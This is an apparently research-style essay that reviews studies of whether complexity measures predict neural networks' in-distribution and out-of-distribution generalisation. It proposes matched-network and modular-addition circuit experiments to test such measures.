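Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared 40 complexity measures on image classifiers. They tried three values for each of seven training choices, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks for CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because differences in that loss would help to predict the results.

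They calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new ID data minus the error rate on the training data. A positive $\tau$ means that the more complex networks tended to have larger gaps.

A single $\tau$ for the whole pool can be misleading. A measure that reflects only a network's depth, and ranks networks of equal depth at random, would have a $\tau$ of 0.36 in this pool because depth affects the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one training choice, then averaged over all seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this stricter test.

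| Measure | $\tau$ for the whole pool | Stricter average |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.43 |

They also tested how much we learn about the gap from a measure when we already know up to two of the training choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054. If we added random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the true gap, it would score 0.050, so even the most successful measure was quite imprecise.

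Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages hide failures. If a measure ranks 90% of pairs correctly in nine settings and none in the tenth, its average error is 19%, but its worst error is 100%. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure failed completely under some change to the training setup, so none did better than a coin flip in the worst case. Most measures worked well when the training set size changed, but all of them worked less well when width and depth changed.

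More recently, *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) made a similar criticism.

These studies concern ID generalisation. In 2021, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tried such measures under distribution shift in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 classifiers on rotated digits and the image collections PACS and VLCS, then tested them on domains left out of training. The table shows the average rank correlation with OOD error for each predictor alone, then for a formula combining it with ID error.

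| Predictor | Alone | With ID error |
|---|---|---|
| ID error | 0.712 | – |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 |
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on the new images | 0.734 | 0.777 |

Path norm looks useful alone but adds no predictive information beyond in-distribution (ID) error. Sensitivity to the input does add some on average, but its correlation was 0.83 on the rotated digits and about zero on PACS and VLCS. Dziugaite and colleagues warned about this kind of failure.

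Vedantam and colleagues also tested whether the measure of distance between domains in Ben-David and colleagues' theory predicts OOD error. The correlation was only about 0.15. One reason is that a network's features can make images from the old and new domains easy to tell apart while its classifier still classifies both correctly.

### Separating complexity from ID accuracy

Path norm illustrates a general problem. Suppose that complexity (C) has a correlation of −0.6 with ID accuracy (I), ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with OOD accuracy (O), and complexity has a correlation of −0.48 with OOD accuracy. The last figure seems to show that simpler networks are more robust. The partial correlation, which holds ID accuracy fixed, is

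$$r_{CO\cdot I} = \frac{r_{CO} - r_{CI}\,r_{IO}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CI}^2)(1-r_{IO}^2)}} = \frac{-0.48 - (-0.6)(0.8)}{0.8 \times 0.6} = 0.$$

Complexity therefore adds nothing to a linear prediction of OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. If complexity's correlation with OOD accuracy were −0.6 instead, the partial correlation would be −0.12/0.48 = −0.25, and complexity would add some information.

This correction works only if the researchers measure ID accuracy precisely. For a network with 95% accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If the measured accuracies in a pool have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the sampling errors are independent, measured and true accuracy correlate at 0.9. In the example above, the partial correlation would then be −0.16 instead of zero. A larger ID test set reduces this error.

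Holding ID accuracy fixed can also create a correlation between complexity and OOD accuracy. Suppose that ID accuracy equals the quality of a network's features minus its complexity, that feature quality and complexity are independent, and that OOD accuracy depends only on feature quality. The plain correlation between complexity and OOD accuracy is then zero. But among networks with equal ID accuracy, the more complex ones must have better features to make up for their complexity, so the partial correlation is 1.

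An engineer could still use this relation for prediction, since ID accuracy and complexity together determine OOD accuracy exactly. But the relation doesn't show that making a network more complex would make it more robust. To test whether it would, researchers have to change complexity directly.

### A pool of matched networks

The number of networks determines how small a correlation the study can detect. The usual calculation transforms a correlation $r$ into

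$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent networks. If $r = 0.3$, then $z = 0.31$. With 48 networks, the number in Banerjee and colleagues' pool, the standard error is 0.149 and the 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about 0.02 to 0.54. That is compatible with almost no relation or a strong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, the study needs about 85 networks.

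It needs more if it tests several measures and shifts. One possible task is to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs, with five shifts:

- photographs from new camera locations
- random pixel noise
- sketches of the same animals
- backgrounds that no longer match the species
- adversarial perturbations of at most 2/255 per pixel

If every network has the same architecture, the number of parameters is constant, which leaves five measures of complexity to test: weight norm, compressed size (an estimate of description length), adaptive sharpness, the LLC and effective dimension. Testing each measure against five distribution shifts makes 25 tests, so a simple correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power then requires about 166 networks.

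The study could use two pools of networks. The first would have 170 that differ only in their random seeds, like the BERT models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested. The second would have 189, seven for each combination of three learning rates, three strengths of weight decay and three kinds of data augmentation. Researchers would train extra networks and keep those within half a point of the same in-distribution accuracy. They would then calculate correlations within small groups, as Jiang and colleagues did, and report the worst result as well as the average.

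Getting enough variation in performance is difficult. Ng and colleagues had to add wrong labels to the training data in most of their experiments to get a wide enough range. Jiang and colleagues consider random labels an artificial way to create variation. Wrong labels would be a problem for this study because they can increase complexity and error together, so networks trained with them belong in a separate analysis.

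A measure would pass if its partial correlation had the predicted sign and was significant for all five shifts in both pools. With 170 networks, a partial correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.15, so even a result near zero would be useful because it would rule out a correlation as strong as 0.3.

A weaker claim could still be true after such a result. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong correlation between flatness and performance from the possibility that the flattest networks all do well but some sharp ones do too. The same distinction applies to other measures, so researchers should also check how the simplest tenth of each pool performs.

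### Networks with known circuits

A good predictor need not be a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The size of its weights appears in a bound on its error, but doubling the weights after training changes none of its answers. The second part of the study would therefore test for causation by changing the circuits.

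Addition modulo 113 suits this purpose because researchers can check which circuit a network contains. They would produce three kinds of network:

- **Memorising:** train on fewer pairs than the critical dataset size, or on more pairs without weight decay.
- **Mixed:** train on half of all pairs, with some wrong labels and no weight decay.
- **Generalising:** train on far more pairs than the critical size, with weight decay.

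These training recipes also differ in the amount of data or the weight decay, and either might explain a difference in robustness. Researchers can hold both constant and compare one network before and after grokking.

Ablation would verify which circuits a network uses. Removing the key frequencies should ruin a generalising network's answers but leave a memorising network's answers to its training pairs intact. Keeping only those frequencies should ruin the memorising network's answers and leave the generalising network's intact. In a mixed network, removing the key frequencies should ruin the answers to unseen pairs, and keeping only those frequencies should ruin the answers to mislabelled pairs.

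Researchers should run the same procedure on untrained networks, where it should find neither circuit. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites two popular interpretability methods that give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

A test also has to vary complexity separately from the kind of circuit. Networks trained near the critical dataset size can end up with either a generalising or a memorising circuit, so researchers can compare the two at roughly equal weight norm. Among generalising networks, they could vary complexity by comparing networks with different numbers of key frequencies or by deleting the frequencies one at a time.

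Solutions with equal norm can have different LLCs, and how the LLC relates to this circuit is an open problem. Levine asks whether, in a region around a known wave-based solution, every exact solution with the lowest LLC uses a single frequency in each active neuron. The smallest case he proposes is addition modulo 5 with nine neurons. A counterexample would show that some of the simplest solutions by this measure can lack the circuit that researchers know how to recognise.

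### Five tests on modular addition

**Held-out pairs.** These only check that researchers have classified each network correctly.

**Skewed frequencies.** In this test, the numbers from 0 to 56 are common and the rest are rare. Researchers train networks on 60% of the pairs with two common numbers and 20% of all other pairs, or about 3,850 pairs in total. The shift then cuts the share of test questions with two common numbers from 90% to 10%. A pure lookup table's accuracy would fall from about 56% to 24%, because it has stored a smaller share of the pairs that are now frequent. A network that has learned the rule should stay near 100%, if this uneven training set is enough to learn it.

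**Noisy embeddings.** Researchers add random noise to the vectors that represent the numbers and test only on training pairs, so that every network starts near 100% accuracy. The noise should be a fixed percentage of each vector's length, because generalising networks tend to have smaller weights and the same absolute noise could disturb them more.

This test could show that a simpler circuit tolerates less noise. If a network used only the frequency $k = 14$, an error of 1.6 degrees in the total angle could make an answer that is off by 8 score higher than the right one. With all five key frequencies, the right answer should lead by much more, so an error of this size would not change which answer scores highest.

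**New tokens.** Researchers introduce a new symbol for a known number, such as "A" for 57, and train only its embedding, using three sums that contain it. They then test the network on other sums with "A", excluding those it originally learned with 57, because training might recover the old embedding and let a memorising network look up its stored answers. Without any examples of the new symbol, every network should score at chance.

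In separate training runs, 5% of the training pairs have an answer that breaks the rule. The test then draws questions only from the training set and raises the share of these exceptions from 5% to 50%. The accuracy of a network that has learned only the rule falls from 95% to 50%, while a network that has stored the exceptions stays at 100%.

In the table, the circuit hypothesis is that a generalising circuit is more robust than a memorising one as long as the rule still holds and the network can encode the input. The hypothesis includes these conditions because there are known shifts to which generalising circuits are not more robust. The complexity hypothesis is that the simpler of two networks loses less accuracy under shift.

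| Test | Circuit hypothesis | Complexity hypothesis | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Generalising networks near 100%, memorising near 1% | No prediction, because there is no shift | None; any other result means the classification is wrong |
| Skewed frequencies | Generalising networks stay near 100%, memorising fall sharply | Among generalising networks, simpler ones lose less | Circuit: both kinds fall equally. Complexity: simpler networks lose as much or more |
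| Noisy embeddings | At equal weight norm, generalising networks tolerate more noise | Networks with fewer frequencies tolerate more noise | Circuit: memorising networks tolerate as much. Complexity: networks with more frequencies tolerate as much or more |
| New tokens | Generalising networks answer most new sums after three examples, memorising stay near chance | Simpler generalising networks need fewer examples | Circuit: both kinds do equally well. Complexity: simpler networks need as many examples or more |
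| Exceptions | Networks that stored the exceptions stay at 100%, those with only the rule fall to 50% | Networks with only the rule lose less than mixed ones, because they are simpler | Circuit: networks with only the rule do as well. Complexity: mixed networks lose less |

If accuracy after a shift has a standard deviation of 10 points among networks of the same kind, testing 17 networks per group gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' means. A skewed-frequency result is uninformative if every generalising network stays at 100% accuracy, because there would be no differences for complexity to explain.

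### Faults to guard against

Choosing a measure after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Vedantam and colleagues tried several versions of many measures and showed the version from each family with the highest correlation with OOD error. They also reversed signs to make correlations positive, so readers cannot tell from the main table whether flatter or sharper networks did better. If ten independent measures have no real relation to OOD error, the strongest correlation among them in a pool of 100 networks is typically about 0.18, positive or negative. Researchers should fix the formula and the predicted sign in advance, or choose them on one set of networks and shifts and test them on another.

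LLC estimates need calibration on losses whose LLC is known, such as $w^2$ and $a^2b^2$, which both have an LLC of 1/2. The usual sampling method, which Levine describes, sets $\beta = 1/\log n$, so $n\beta$ is about 464 for 3,831 training examples. With $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, even a perfect sampler would then return 0.50 for the first loss and 0.38 for the second, because the logarithm in the volume law still matters at this size. Estimates for two models with equal LLCs can therefore differ by about 25%. If the ranking of the networks changes with the sampler's settings, the estimates are not reliable enough for this study.

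ID accuracy is a poor control when every network is close to 100%, because it hardly varies and even a weak complexity measure can seem to be a better predictor. Loss on held-out data is more informative. A network that gives each right answer a probability of 90% has the same accuracy as one that gives it 99.9%, but their losses are 0.15 and 0.0014 bits. The study should control for both accuracy and loss.

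Researchers also have to check the circuits on the shifted inputs, since some attention heads in Li and colleagues' networks changed roles there. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a translation model with two possible explanations of how it handles gender: it uses a person's profession as a clue, or it uses gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, so researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on OOD inputs. In modular addition, repeating the ablations at every step would show whether the circuit has failed or another circuit has overridden it.

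### A predictive theory as an open problem

These experiments could show which measures and circuits correlate with robustness, but would not explain which rule a network will learn. In 2026, Levine listed a predictive theory of OOD generalisation as an open problem and gave a small version of it, based on the game in which an agent has to reach a coin.

The game takes place on a line. The coin is at the right-hand end in most training episodes and at a random position in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate the best moves. The test is a position where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different moves.

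Solving Levine's problem means finding the probability, over random starting weights, that the network follows "move right" in this position, and how that probability depends on $\varepsilon$, the network's width and the way the input encodes positions. For linear policies, Levine says that a theorem already gives the answer and that the outcome depends on the encoding, not the starting weights. Standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same result under certain conditions. For networks of finite width, the problem is open even with two neurons and $\varepsilon = 0$.

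An experiment can test a proposed formula, but it cannot replace the theorem. Training 1,000 networks from different starting weights would estimate the probability to within about 3 percentage points.

Marty and colleagues' description-length theory predicts how much data it takes for the preferred rule to change, but not how often networks trained on the same data will learn each rule. Suppose that "go to the coin" takes 50 more bits to describe than "move right", the coin's position is random in 1% of the examples, and "move right" is wrong in half of those. Encoding the errors of "move right" takes about 0.045 bits per example, so "go to the coin" gives the shorter total description, and should become the preferred rule, after roughly 1,100 examples.
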